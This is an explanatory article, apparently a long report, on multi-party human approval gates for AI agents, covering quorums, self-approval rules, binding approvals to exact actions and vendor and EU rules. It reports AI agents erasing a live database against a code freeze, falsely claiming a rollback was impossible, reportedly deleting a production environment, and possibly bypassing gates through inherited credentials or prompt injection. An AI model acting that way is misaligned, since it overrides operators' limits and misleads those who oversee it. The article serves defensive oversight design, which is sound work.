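# Multi-party human approval of AI actions: how it works, what biometric checks add, and how it fails

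## What multi-party approval is and why it is applied to AI agents

Multi-party approval requires two or more people to agree to a sensitive action before it can go ahead. Banks have long used it for large commitments of money, and the United States uses it in handling nuclear weapons. Companies now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions, such as sending a payment or changing a live database.

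The approval gate is the point at which the system holds an action for approval. The requester is the person or agent that asks for the action, and an approver is a person entitled to allow or refuse it. Many gates require a quorum, written m-of-n, which means that at least m of n named approvers must agree. A two-person rule means that no person can cause the action alone.

Many approval prompts involve only one person, usually the one who gave the agent its task. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a scientific computing platform where a coding agent waits for its user to approve or reject a job before submitting it. Multi-party approval applies when that user's approval alone is not enough.

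### One payment, from proposal to record

Suppose a company's accounts-payable office runs an AI agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and prepares payments. The agent proposes to pay $480,000 to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. Under company policy, two of the four finance managers must approve the payment.

The agent first has to turn a task such as "Pay the outstanding invoices" into something specific enough for a person to approve. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agents, teaches students to prepare an exact "intent" that records the targets, values and timing, along with the conditions that must still hold when the action runs. For an invoice payment, the intent would include the payee, the account number, the amount, the invoice, and the condition that the invoice is still unpaid.

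Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes a live system for approving the actions of AI agents. The payments company issues special credentials for agents. When an agent uses one to attempt an action that a rule covers, Stripe returns an error and opens an approval request. It emails the reviewers whom the customer has named individually, and they can answer in a web dashboard or a phone app.

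The gate also has to identify who is responding. It may require only a login, but *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) requires each approver to sign the request with a cryptographic key held on their own device. The document is a single-author Internet-Draft, which is a proposal, not an internet standard, but it describes the parts of a gate in unusual detail.

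The two schemes count parties differently. Stripe treats an agent's credential as an actor independent of the account's administrator, so when the sole owner of a business approves their own agent's request, the agent and the owner count as two parties. Under Schrock's rules, a quorum of two requires two people, neither of whom started the request. One person would therefore check the supplier's new account number under Stripe's arrangement, and two would under Schrock's.

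The managers can approve, refuse or not respond. At Stripe, a refusal discards the action. Schrock makes a signed refusal final, so no later vote can turn it into an approval. Stripe's requests expire after 14 days, while Schrock's default allows 15 minutes between the first signature and any later one. The short window gives an attacker less time to influence the remaining approver. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing company agents, lets a timeout either end the action or keep it on hold, and neither outcome treats silence as approval.

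Two approvals should still not be enough to send the money. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer between agents and their tools in which a human approval only updates the recorded state, and the system then runs its policy check again. This recheck can stop a second payment if someone has paid the invoice by hand in the meantime. The last step is record-keeping. Stripe logs the request and the decision, and separately reports whether the approved action succeeded or failed. UT Austin recommends a receipt that names the approver and lists the observed effects, which staff can check against the bank's own data rather than the agent's account of what it did.

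### Where the idea comes from

The best-known form of multi-party approval is the American military's "two-man rule" for nuclear weapons, which Reiter dates to the late 1950s in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*. The rule required two people to act simultaneously to fire a weapon, which reduced the risk that a single deranged officer could set one off. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, Fred Iklé, who had studied the problem at the think tank RAND, recalled that before 1957 a lone airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon.

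Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), each member of a two-person team must know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and step in to stop one. A violation occurs as soon as a lone individual has the opportunity to tamper, even if no one touches anything. The two-person rule covers guarding nuclear weapons, not deciding to use them, a distinction that popular accounts blur. A December 2024 instruction from the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) still refers to two-person control teams but names the president as the sole authority for using nuclear weapons.

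Banking has long used multi-party controls, and Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* gives their history in the chapter *Banking and Bookkeeping*. Double-entry bookkeeping posts each transaction to two books. In all but the smallest firms, different clerks kept the two books, so most frauds needed at least two people. Anderson distinguishes two methods that writers often confuse. In dual control, two or more people jointly authorize one transaction. In functional separation, they do different parts of it: one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, and a third matches the invoice and raises the cheque. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, explains in its manual *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004) that work is split so that one person's work serves as proof of another's.

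If one accounts-payable agent matches the invoice, updates the supplier's record and drafts the payment, it does the work of several clerks who used to check one another. The human approvers then have to make up for the lost checks. Anderson reserves dual control for cases where detection comes late and recovery is hard, such as a bank's guarantee of somebody else's loan. A payment to a changed supplier account is similar if nobody notices until the real supplier asks for its money.

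Computer security adopted the principle from accounting as separation of duties. In 1987 the computer scientist Dave Clark and the accountant Dave Wilson published a formal model in which each permission links a user, an approved procedure and the data it may change, and the permissions as a whole must keep duties separate. Such systems have to record which transactions one manager has signed and which still need a second signature. *Banking and Bookkeeping* notes that the model keeps the books in balance but does not stop anyone from paying cash into the wrong bank account.

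The modern reference text is AC-3(2), a short entry in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. It calls for "dual authorization", which means that two authorized people must approve certain commands and actions, chosen by the organization, before the system executes them. NIST gives insider threats as the reason, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and warns organizations to weigh the risk of delay where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. A companion entry on system changes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, adds that both people need the skill to tell whether the change is correct.

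AC-3(2) does not mention AI, but its parent control already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", which fairly describes an agent. NIST has been adapting the catalogue to AI systems since it published a concept paper in August 2025.

### Four dangers

An agent can do damage by honest mistake. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database belonging to the company SaaStr, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked. According to UT Austin, the freeze existed only as an instruction, one credential opened both the test system and the live one, and no human saw the exact command before it ran. A second person can catch an error like this if they see the command itself and know enough to recognize it as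 wrong. For example, a finance manager with the purchase order open can see that $480,000 should have been $48,000.

The agent may also be misled by text that an attacker planted in an email or document, which security engineers call prompt injection. The supplier's "new bank details" could come from such an email. Schrock argues that an agent misled in this way cannot act alone if a quorum must approve its actions. That is true, but whether the quorum catches the fraud depends on how its members check the request. A manager who phones the supplier on the number in the old contract will uncover it, but one who only rereads the forged email or the agent's summary of it probably will not. Adding a third person who reads the same email changes little.

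Dual control was originally meant to stop dishonest insiders. For example, a clerk might replace a supplier's account number with their own and let the agent make the payment. An honest approver can refuse it, but two colluding approvers will not, and Schrock's draft forbids implementers to call a quorum collusion-proof. If approvers do collude, there is still a signed record of who agreed. Approval must also be required at the right step. *Banking and Bookkeeping* describes a bank that did not audit changes of address until a cashier found that he could change a customer's address, issue an extra card and change the address back. A company that requires approval for payments but lets any clerk edit supplier records has the same weakness.

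Someone who steals an account can approve actions under its owner's name. A quorum helps because one stolen key yields only one of the two required approvals. It doesn't help if a thief takes both keys or if one person controls two enrolled identities. Schrock's gate therefore checks that both the names and the keys differ, because a single device enrolled under two names would otherwise count twice.

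In principle, a second person can address all four dangers, but the rule guarantees only an opportunity to refuse. If the second manager approves every request, the clerk's fraud and the agent's misreading both still go through.

### What changes when the requester is an agent

A clerk who wants $480,000 released has to prepare the request and then take it to a colleague, whereas an agent can produce requests all day with almost no effort. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which lists the approval gate among its patterns, warns that too many prompts lead people to approve by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. Schrock recommends keeping quorums for rare, high-consequence actions. Baseline guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, similarly lets agents read data freely but asks for stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers, for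 financial transactions and deletions.

Requiring approval also slows agents down. An agent that works overnight has to wait for approvers who are asleep, and the delay creates pressure to loosen the rule. An agent can even change the rule itself if its permissions allow it. *PegasusAI Studio* always asks the user before an agent writes outside the user's own project folders, because a stray write there could alter the settings that determine when the agent must ask.

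Stripe also lets an agent attach a written reason to its approval request, which helps a busy reviewer but is risky because the reviewer may rely on it. A clerk making a bad request may seem nervous or vague, but an agent can justify a wrong payment as fluently as a right one. The Replit agent's false report about the rollback shows how unreliable an agent's statements can be.

Finally, an agent acts through credentials that a person or department gave it, so a payment can be logged under a valid user who never considered it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* treats approval as the remedy because approval separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organization's authority to allow it. Vendors have begun to use this as a selling point. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026), the three companies are working on a model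 for high-risk actions that emphasizes proving which person authorized them.

### Three questions for any gate

A sound approval requires that the approvers approved this exact action, that they were the right people, and that they judged it. Software can largely check the first two. Schrock's gate compares a digital fingerprint of the action with the one each approver signed, so changing one digit of the supplier's account number voids the approvals. It also checks that each signer is on the list for this action, that the signers are different people with different keys, and that there are enough of them. If any check fails, or the software cannot interpret part of the evidence, the gate rejects the action. An auditor can repeat the checks later without contacting the company that ran the gate.

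A valid signature shows that someone used the approver's key, but Schrock says explicitly that it does not prove the approver understood the request. The draft's substitute is the time between an approver's first view of the request and their signature. If an approver signed a $480,000 payment to a new account after two seconds, that would be decent evidence that they had not properly reviewed it. But such evidence usually turns up after the money has gone. The timings also come from the same system that collected the approvals, so Schrock advises treating them with suspicion unless the system's operator has signed them.

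## Choosing which actions need approval and who may give it

An accounts-payable agent may read hundreds of invoices before it proposes a single payment, so two managers cannot approve everything it does. The company has to decide which actions should wait for approval, usually based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

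AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* uses these tests to sort agent actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without asking. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person. UT Austin adds a stricter tier for irreversible or destructive actions, such as deleting data, which need two people or an emergency procedure. Together the two schemes give four controls, and a finance department might assign them like this:

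| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and match them to orders | There is nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Draft a payment without sending it | Yes, by deleting the draft | Automatic |
| Put a disputed invoice on hold | Yes, though the supplier may complain | Notify |
| Pay a regular supplier's $900 invoice | Only if the supplier returns the money | One approver |
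| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, until a payment goes out | Two approvers |
| Pay $480,000 to a new account | Probably not | Two approvers |
| Delete the live supplier database | Only if a recent backup works | Two approvers |

Changing bank details is the easiest of these actions to put in the wrong tier because it looks like clerical work. A clerk can reverse the change in seconds, but that will not bring back a payment already sent to the wrong account. The tier should therefore reflect the worst outcome the action makes possible. Technical difficulty is a poor guide, because one short command can erase a database, while a program that takes an agent all night to write does no harm until somebody runs it.

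Whether an action is reversible can also depend on a separate setting. The data-storage company Snowflake lets customers require approval for a fixed list of operations. According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the list does not include deleting a table, but it does include shortening the period for which the system retains old data. Staff can recover from a mistaken deletion while the old data still exists, so shortening that period can make the loss permanent. Most of the other operations on the list concern control of the account: switching off multi-factor authentication, granting administrator roles, changing network rules or deactivating encryption keys. Snowflake wants to protect customers from ransomware, because an attacker with one administrator's account could otherwise deactivate the keys and leave the customer's data unreadable.

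Numerical thresholds suit payments, but a threshold on each transaction can miss the total. If a customer-service agent needs approval only for refunds above $1,000, a malfunction could lead it to issue 5,000 refunds of $40, giving away $200,000 without any review. Stripe lets companies base a rule on the number of requests in a given period as well as on the amount. Only one active rule can apply to an action, so the company has to put both conditions in the same rule and join them with "or". If it joins them with "and", a single large refund will go through without review.

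Stripe also lets a rule apply only to agents. By default, it requires approval when an agent's credential is used to issue a refund, cancel a subscription, convert currency or send money out of the account. An employee who issues the same refund by hand does not trigger these default rules. A rule can also block an action outright, which suits actions that no approver should be able to allow.

AWS recommends building the tiers into the gateway through which an agent reaches its tools, so that software enforces them before the agent can act. A policy written only in a staff handbook works only if the agent or the person running it chooses to follow it.

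### Who may approve

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined, all in commercial or public use, let users approve or reject individual operations as the agent works. Users know what they wanted, so they can judge well whether the agent has misunderstood, but they are a poor check on their own bad ideas or fraud. Multi-party approval therefore usually starts with a rule that people can't approve their own requests.

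The ban on approving one's own request is harder to apply when an agent makes the request, because someone has to decide whether the person behind the agent counts as the requester. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a rule for this for its coding agent, Copilot. Copilot submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people review before it joins the main code. Many projects require a certain number of approvals first. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count towards that number, so another reviewer must approve it.

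Without this rule, developers could avoid a colleague's review by asking Copilot to write their code. On a project that requires one approval, they could approve Copilot's code themselves, but would need a colleague to approve code they wrote personally. GitHub in effect treats the developer and the agent as one party, whereas Stripe counts them as two. A company that uses Stripe can get closer to GitHub's rule by naming reviewers who do not run the agent.

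By default, a Snowflake rule requires two approvals and counts the requester's own if the requester is on the list of approvers. The two approvals can therefore come from the requester and one colleague. A customer who wants approval from two people besides the requester can either turn off self-approval or raise the minimum to three. The minimum can be set anywhere from 1 to 20, but Snowflake advises customers never to go below 2, to prevent one person from acting alone.

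The approvers must also be different people. Snowflake does not let service users (accounts for software) act as approvers, and it requires each approver to have multi-factor authentication and a validated email address. An agent with its own service account can therefore request a protected operation but cannot vote to approve it. However, Snowflake collects votes through its web interface, so an agent operating a logged-in approver's browser could cast a vote that appears to come from the approver.

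Companies can name approvers individually or by role, and Stripe allows both. Naming a role keeps the rule working when staff leave, but everyone who later receives that role also becomes an approver. If administrators are the approvers, an attacker who can add an administrator may be able to add a reviewer who will approve their requests. A company that assigns reviews to administrators therefore has good reason to require approval for inviting new ones, which Stripe allows.

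Some policies also require roles to approve in a set order. For the $480,000 payment, the manager who bought the goods might first confirm that they arrived, and then the treasurer would decide whether to release the money. Each person answers a question they are equipped to answer, and the treasurer does not spend time on a payment the manager would have refused. However, approving in sequence takes longer, and the treasurer may treat the manager's approval as proof that nothing is wrong. Snowflake's rules have no setting for order. They contain one list of approvers and a minimum number of approvals, and the approvers review the request independently. A single rejection ends the request.

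### Protecting the rules themselves

These restrictions don't help if one administrator can switch them off, so every Snowflake policy must include a rule that requires approval for changes to the policy itself. The same rule covers changes to single sign-on, which lets employees log in to many services with one account, because whoever controls it controls who can log in as an approver. Snowflake recommends making this rule at least as strict as any other. If changing the policy took two approvals and deactivating the encryption keys took four, an attacker with two approvals could first change the policy to require fewer approvals for deactivating the keys.

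The approvers' accounts need similar protection. While someone is an approver in an active policy, Snowflake blocks attempts to delete their account and requires approval to reset their password, change their email address or disable their multi-factor authentication. Otherwise, an administrator could reset a colleague's password, log in as that colleague and supply the second vote.

Stripe customers can choose to require approval for creating, changing or deleting an approval rule, but Stripe's default rules for agents do not include this requirement. By default, only administrators can edit the rules, and they can also delete the default ones. Unless a company adds the requirement, a single administrator can remove its payment approvals.

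### Deadlines, silence and emergencies

An approval gate needs one deadline for answering a request and another for using the approval. At Snowflake, a request stays open for three days by default and 14 at most. Once it has enough approvals, the requester has three days to submit exactly the same command again, because Snowflake does not run it automatically. Stripe completes the action as soon as a reviewer approves it, which may be almost two weeks after the agent asked. UT Austin's example approval lasts 15 minutes. A short limit suits actions whose circumstances change quickly, while a longer one gives approvers in other time zones time to answer.

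If no reviewer answers, the silence should not count as approval. UT Austin wants the blocked agent to report why it stopped and what state it found, and to prepare a new proposal without carrying it out. AWS recommends passing the request to backup reviewers or falling back to a safe default, and monitoring the queue so that someone notices when requests pile up. Backup reviewers should meet the same conditions as the original ones, so that a dishonest requester can't get easier approval by waiting until a strict manager is away.

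For a payment, the safe default is to keep the money, but other cases are harder. Suppose a security agent finds at 3 a.m. that an intruder is using an employee's account. Waiting for two approvers gives the intruder more time, so the company might let the agent suspend the account by itself, which is easy to reverse, and reserve deletion for people. The company has to make that choice in advance, because an agent should not be able to decide for itself that an emergency exempts it from the rules.

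Engineers call an emergency override "break-glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. UT Austin recommends stronger identity checks for anyone who uses one, along with detailed logging and a review afterwards. Snowflake allows only its own staff to use the override. The customer must file a formal support ticket if all the approvers are unavailable, a faulty policy has locked out the administrators, or a security incident cannot wait. This stops a single rogue administrator from using the override directly, but the customer depends on how well Snowflake's support staff can tell a real emergency from a fake one.

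Planning ahead makes overrides rarer. Snowflake advises customers to have more than one top-level administrator and to review the list of approvers every quarter. If a company names three approvers, requires two of them to approve each action and then loses two to other jobs, it can no longer approve actions the normal way.

### The missing second approval at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent at Amazon had disrupted a live service by making a change without the second person's approval it normally needed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes that report, cites four people familiar with the matter who described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment"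 in which the service ran. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, in which it blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as telling the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

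The sides also disagree about a second incident. The Financial Times cited Amazon employees who said that Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool, had contributed to an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, which does not settle what the tool did.

The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than the headlines suggested. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Both accounts attribute the interruption to a change that the engineer's permissions should not have allowed. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But if the Financial Times' sources are correct, an agent that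 had inherited the engineer's role, rather than the engineer, chose the deletion, and that is why excess permissions that might have been harmless in a careful person's account became dangerous.

Kiro's default request for authorization would not have supplied the missing approval either. AWS's guidance cites Kiro as an example of tiered oversight, with a supervised mode for reviewing each action and an autopilot mode for trusted work. Supervised mode can prevent actions that Kiro's user doesn't expect, but approval by a second engineer is a separate control, and AWS has to enforce it where Kiro's user cannot switch it off.

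After the incident, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The phrase could mean that a colleague reviews each change, or only that a colleague reviews who gets access. If the review covers only access, an agent that later uses an engineer's approved access can still delete something that neither the engineer nor the reviewer expected.

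Amazon is unlikely to be the only company with this problem. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells code-checking software and so benefits from concern about AI-written code. It covered developers' checks of their own work, so it does not measure how often a second person reviews the code.

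An approval gate can't stop an agent whose inherited permissions let it go around the gate. Suppose the accounts-payable agent must ask two managers before it uses the payment tool, but it also holds a finance manager's password for the bank's website. The agent can pay the supplier through the website without asking either manager. It may do this without any malicious intent, for example because the payment tool returned an error and it tried the website next. Wang and colleagues attribute the Replit database deletion to similarly excessive access.

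One remedy is to give the agent its own identity with fewer permissions than the person who runs it. Stripe's special credentials for agents do this, but its default agent rules don't protect a developer who connects an agent with an ordinary credential. The company can also enforce approval in the system that carries out the action. Snowflake's database engine intercepts a protected command when it arrives, so the approval requirement does not depend on which tool the agent uses. Permissions can also widen over time, especially if users click "always allow", so a company needs to recheck them after the initial set-up.

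### The disputed reports of March 2026

A second dispute followed within weeks, over Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. An internal document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the causes of a longer run of incidents. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC and the Financial Times both saw documents with such wording, and someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

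The Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied this to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In a public statement, it also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

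Business Insider then reported a broader measure, which NDTV summarizes. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 of the most important retail systems would need two people to review a change before making it, and would have to use an internal tool for documentation and approval. In an internal document, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, described the measures as temporary and said they would add "controlled friction".

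Amazon's denial and the Business Insider report can both be true. The company denied having a special requirement for engineers who use AI, and the reported reset covered changes to important systems regardless of who or what wrote them. The broader rule makes more sense because a reviewer may not know whether an AI tool suggested a change, and an engineer who wants to avoid a second review could just not mention the tool.

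The largest reported loss that week also illustrates the problem of bypassing a gate, although no AI was involved as far as the reports show. NDTV says that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, after someone changed the live system without going through the formal documentation and approval process. The live system evidently accepted a change that had skipped that process, so requiring a second reviewer would not have helped unless Amazon had also closed that route.

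### Two-person confirmation in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, includes a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. This is much narrower than a general rule for agents. Remote biometric identification systems compare people's faces, voices or other bodily features with a database to identify them without their active involvement. Under the article's fifth paragraph, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

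Suppose a stadium's cameras record an assault and the software matches the attacker's face to a name in a database. Before the stadium bans the named person, the article requires two qualified people to each confirm the match, but it does not require both of them to approve the ban. In a company's approval gate, the approvers usually authorize an action and may or may not verify the facts behind it.

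Under *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and the two may come from the same organization or different ones. The recital also says the requirement should not create unnecessary burdens or delays, and suggests that having the system log the separate checks automatically could be enough. The Act's rule is therefore looser than GitHub's about who may take part but stricter about skill, since GitHub's rule for Copilot's changes does not require the second reviewer to be competent to judge them.

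The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot waive the requirement on its own because two checks would be inconvenient, but a legislature can remove it in some of the settings where a false match does the most harm.

Article 14(5) does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets 2 December 2027 as its start date for this class of system. The Act will cover a system on the market before then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not their design changes.

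Article 14(5) does not require two more people to confirm the match when a finance manager uses a fingerprint or face scan to approve a payment. The manager takes part knowingly, and the system checks a claimed identity instead of searching for an unknown person. The European Commission's *Biometrics* guidance excludes unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account from remote biometric identification for this reason.

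## Tying an approval to one exact action

After the right people approve a payment, the company still has to make sure it sends the payment they saw. Security engineers use the term binding for tying each approval to one exact action, so that nobody can use it for another. Without binding, two finance managers could approve $480,000 for a supplier's new account, and the agent could then send a different sum under the same approval. This could happen by accident, for example if the agent rereads the invoice while waiting for approval and revises the amount.

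*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect an action. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. If the agent asks a manager to reply "yes" in its chat, anyone who can write to that chat can supply the approval. The agent can't invent a one-time code from the manager's phone, but the code isn't tied to a particular payment.

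### From proposal to payment

Kodathala and colleagues built ASU (Agent Step-Up), an approval gate that runs on a separate computer outside the agent's control. They don't claim to have invented its parts, and a Microsoft design already binds approvals in much the same way, but ASU shows the whole sequence. For the $480,000 payment, it would work as follows.

The gate starts by fixing every detail that matters:

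| Detail | Value the managers approve | Risk if the approval leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Payee and account | The supplier's name and full account number | The money goes to another account |
| Amount and currency | 480,000.00 US dollars | The agent sends 480,000 pounds |
| Invoice | One invoice number | The company pays one invoice twice and another not at all |
| Condition | The invoice is still unpaid | The agent repeats a payment that someone made by hand |
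| Expiry | A fixed time | The approval outlasts the facts behind it |

ASU gives each of the agent's tools a list of permitted arguments and refuses any request that contains others. A payment request can contain only one amount and one currency.

Next, the gate puts the request into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order. Otherwise, a computer comparing the texts "$480,000" and "480000.00 USD" would find them different, although they are the same amount. Even small differences in format can cause a mismatch. Microsoft's design writes decimal numbers in its own way, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would fail to match if a program in another language checked them. The error is at least safe, because a mismatch leads to a refusal.

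The gate computes a digest from the standard form, which serves as a short fingerprint of the whole request. ASU uses SHA-256, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same digest, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. The scheme relies on the assumption that nobody can find two different requests with the same digest.

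Managers cannot judge a payment from a 256-bit number, so they also need a trusted display, which describes the action in words that the agent cannot alter. ASU generates this description from the same stored data as the digest. The display lists every recipient at the top, shows each value exactly as the system will use it, and makes hidden characters visible. The agent's own explanation appears only in a collapsed box that ASU labels as untrusted.

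Each manager then signs with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. ASU sends the manager's phone a challenge that combines the payment's digest, the approval request's number and a random value ASU never reuses. The resulting signature is valid only for this payment and this request. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to create one.

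The phone signs the challenge without displaying it, so the manager relies on a web page, which could show one payment while requesting a signature for another. Kodathala and colleagues therefore assume in their security proof, which they checked with a program called Tamarin, that the page shows the payment being signed. They also assume that approvers decide from the trusted details, not from the agent's explanation, and that only the rightful owner can register a person's first passkey. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a way for the protection to fail.

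Before releasing the money, the gate checks that the signature matches the manager's registered key and that the approval has not expired. It then marks the approval as used, in a single operation, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both succeed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. For example, if the bank sends the $480,000 but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may conclude that the payment failed. It cannot pay again with the used approval, so someone has a chance to check with the bank first.

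The gate executes the copy of the payment that it stored at the start. If the agent resubmits the payment with different details, ASU refuses it. The stored copy can still become outdated. Zhou and Zhang point out that an approval can stop being valid before a delayed action runs, for example because a contact's details have changed. This is another reason for the gate to recheck the payment's conditions just before it pays.

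Finally, ASU records each step in a log whose entries are linked by digests, which makes later tampering detectable. It also keeps the signed approval as a receipt that an outsider can verify. ASU takes about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and about as long to verify a signature, not counting network delays, so almost all the waiting is for people to respond.

Many popular tools for building agents lack parts of this sequence. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could measure whether an approval was tied to the exact action in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied it fully, one tied it partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. From their reading of the tools' interfaces, the researchers concluded that none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. The audit covered the tools' default features, and a careful developer can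 add some of the missing protection.

### The precedent in European payment rules

European banks have had to tie approvals to specific payments for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for "strong customer authentication", in which the payer proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and a physical trait. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

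For online payments, the regulation also requires "dynamic linking". The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so that changing either one makes it invalid. The bank must also protect the information shown to the payer against tampering. These rules require a form of both binding and trusted display.

They leave the technical method open. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the payer's device does not have to compute the code, so a bank can compute it on its own servers.

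Amount and payee cover most of what can go wrong with a simple payment, but other actions have more details that matter. An email, for instance, has a text, attachments and possibly several recipients, and an approver can't object to details the screen doesn't show. Kodathala and colleagues tested a display that showed only the payee and the amount, though the gate still tied the approval to every detail. Attacks succeeded against a simulated approver 20% of the time with this display and 6% with the full one.

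The European rule for batches might also be too loose for an accounts-payable office. When a payer approves many payments at once, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but the rule does not explicitly require it to fix how much each payee receives. If an agent prepares forty month-end payments, the company's own gate should include every line in the digest.

Some payments are exempt from dynamic linking. A payer can put regular payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the bank may then skip strong authentication for payments to them. Changing the list still requires strong authentication, so that change becomes the critical step, just like changing a supplier's bank details. The regulation also exempts payment systems made only for businesses if the authorities consider them at least as secure. A company therefore can't assume that its bank will tie each approval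 to the exact payment its agent makes.

The EU is updating the payment law behind these rules. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new package on 29 October 2026, but as of 2 November the European Parliament still had to vote on the text, so it was not yet law (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the new regulation will take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication.

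### Sending the request to the approver's own device

A company also needs a way to reach the managers outside the agent's own chat. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies a standard for this, called CIBA. It is designed for situations such as a bank teller checking a customer's identity or a shopper using a phone to authorize a payment at a till. In each case, the person uses their own device to approve a request that someone else started on another device.

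In the payment example, the company's payment software sends a request to its identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. The request names the manager who must approve. The provider replies with a random request number and an expiry time, which is two minutes in the standard's example, and then contacts the manager's phone. The manager proves their identity there and approves or refuses. The software either asks repeatedly for the result or waits for the provider to send it. If the manager approves, the software receives an access token, a digital pass for the service it wants to use. It can exchange the request number for a token only once.

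CIBA keeps the manager's answer out of the agent's chat, but it does not by itself bind that answer to the payment. Its optional "binding message" is a short text shown on both devices. The message may be just a random code, which helps a shopper see that the request on their phone belongs to the till in front of them but doesn't tie the approval to a particular account number.

The software that requests approval also writes the message the manager sees. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a guide from a company that sells login services, suggests CIBA for agents that trade stocks or transfer money. In its sample code, the developer writes a fixed question and the software inserts a value from the agent's request. This is safer than letting the agent write the whole message, but the manager sees only the values the developer chose to include.

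An extension to CIBA can carry structured details such as the payee and amount. Kodathala and colleagues point out that these details still come from the requesting system and that the approval produces a token, not the person's signature on the details. Anyone who holds such a token can use it. A company can partly address this by putting the payment's digest inside the token and having the payment service compare it with the payment it receives. ASU offers this as an option.

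CIBA also handles one person per request, so if two managers must approve, the company has to send two requests and count the answers itself. To stop strangers from sending requests to someone's phone, a provider can require a secret code, which the software must ask the user for each time. This works when the user is present, such as a shopper at a till, but not when an agent prepares payments overnight.

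### Collecting several signatures for one action

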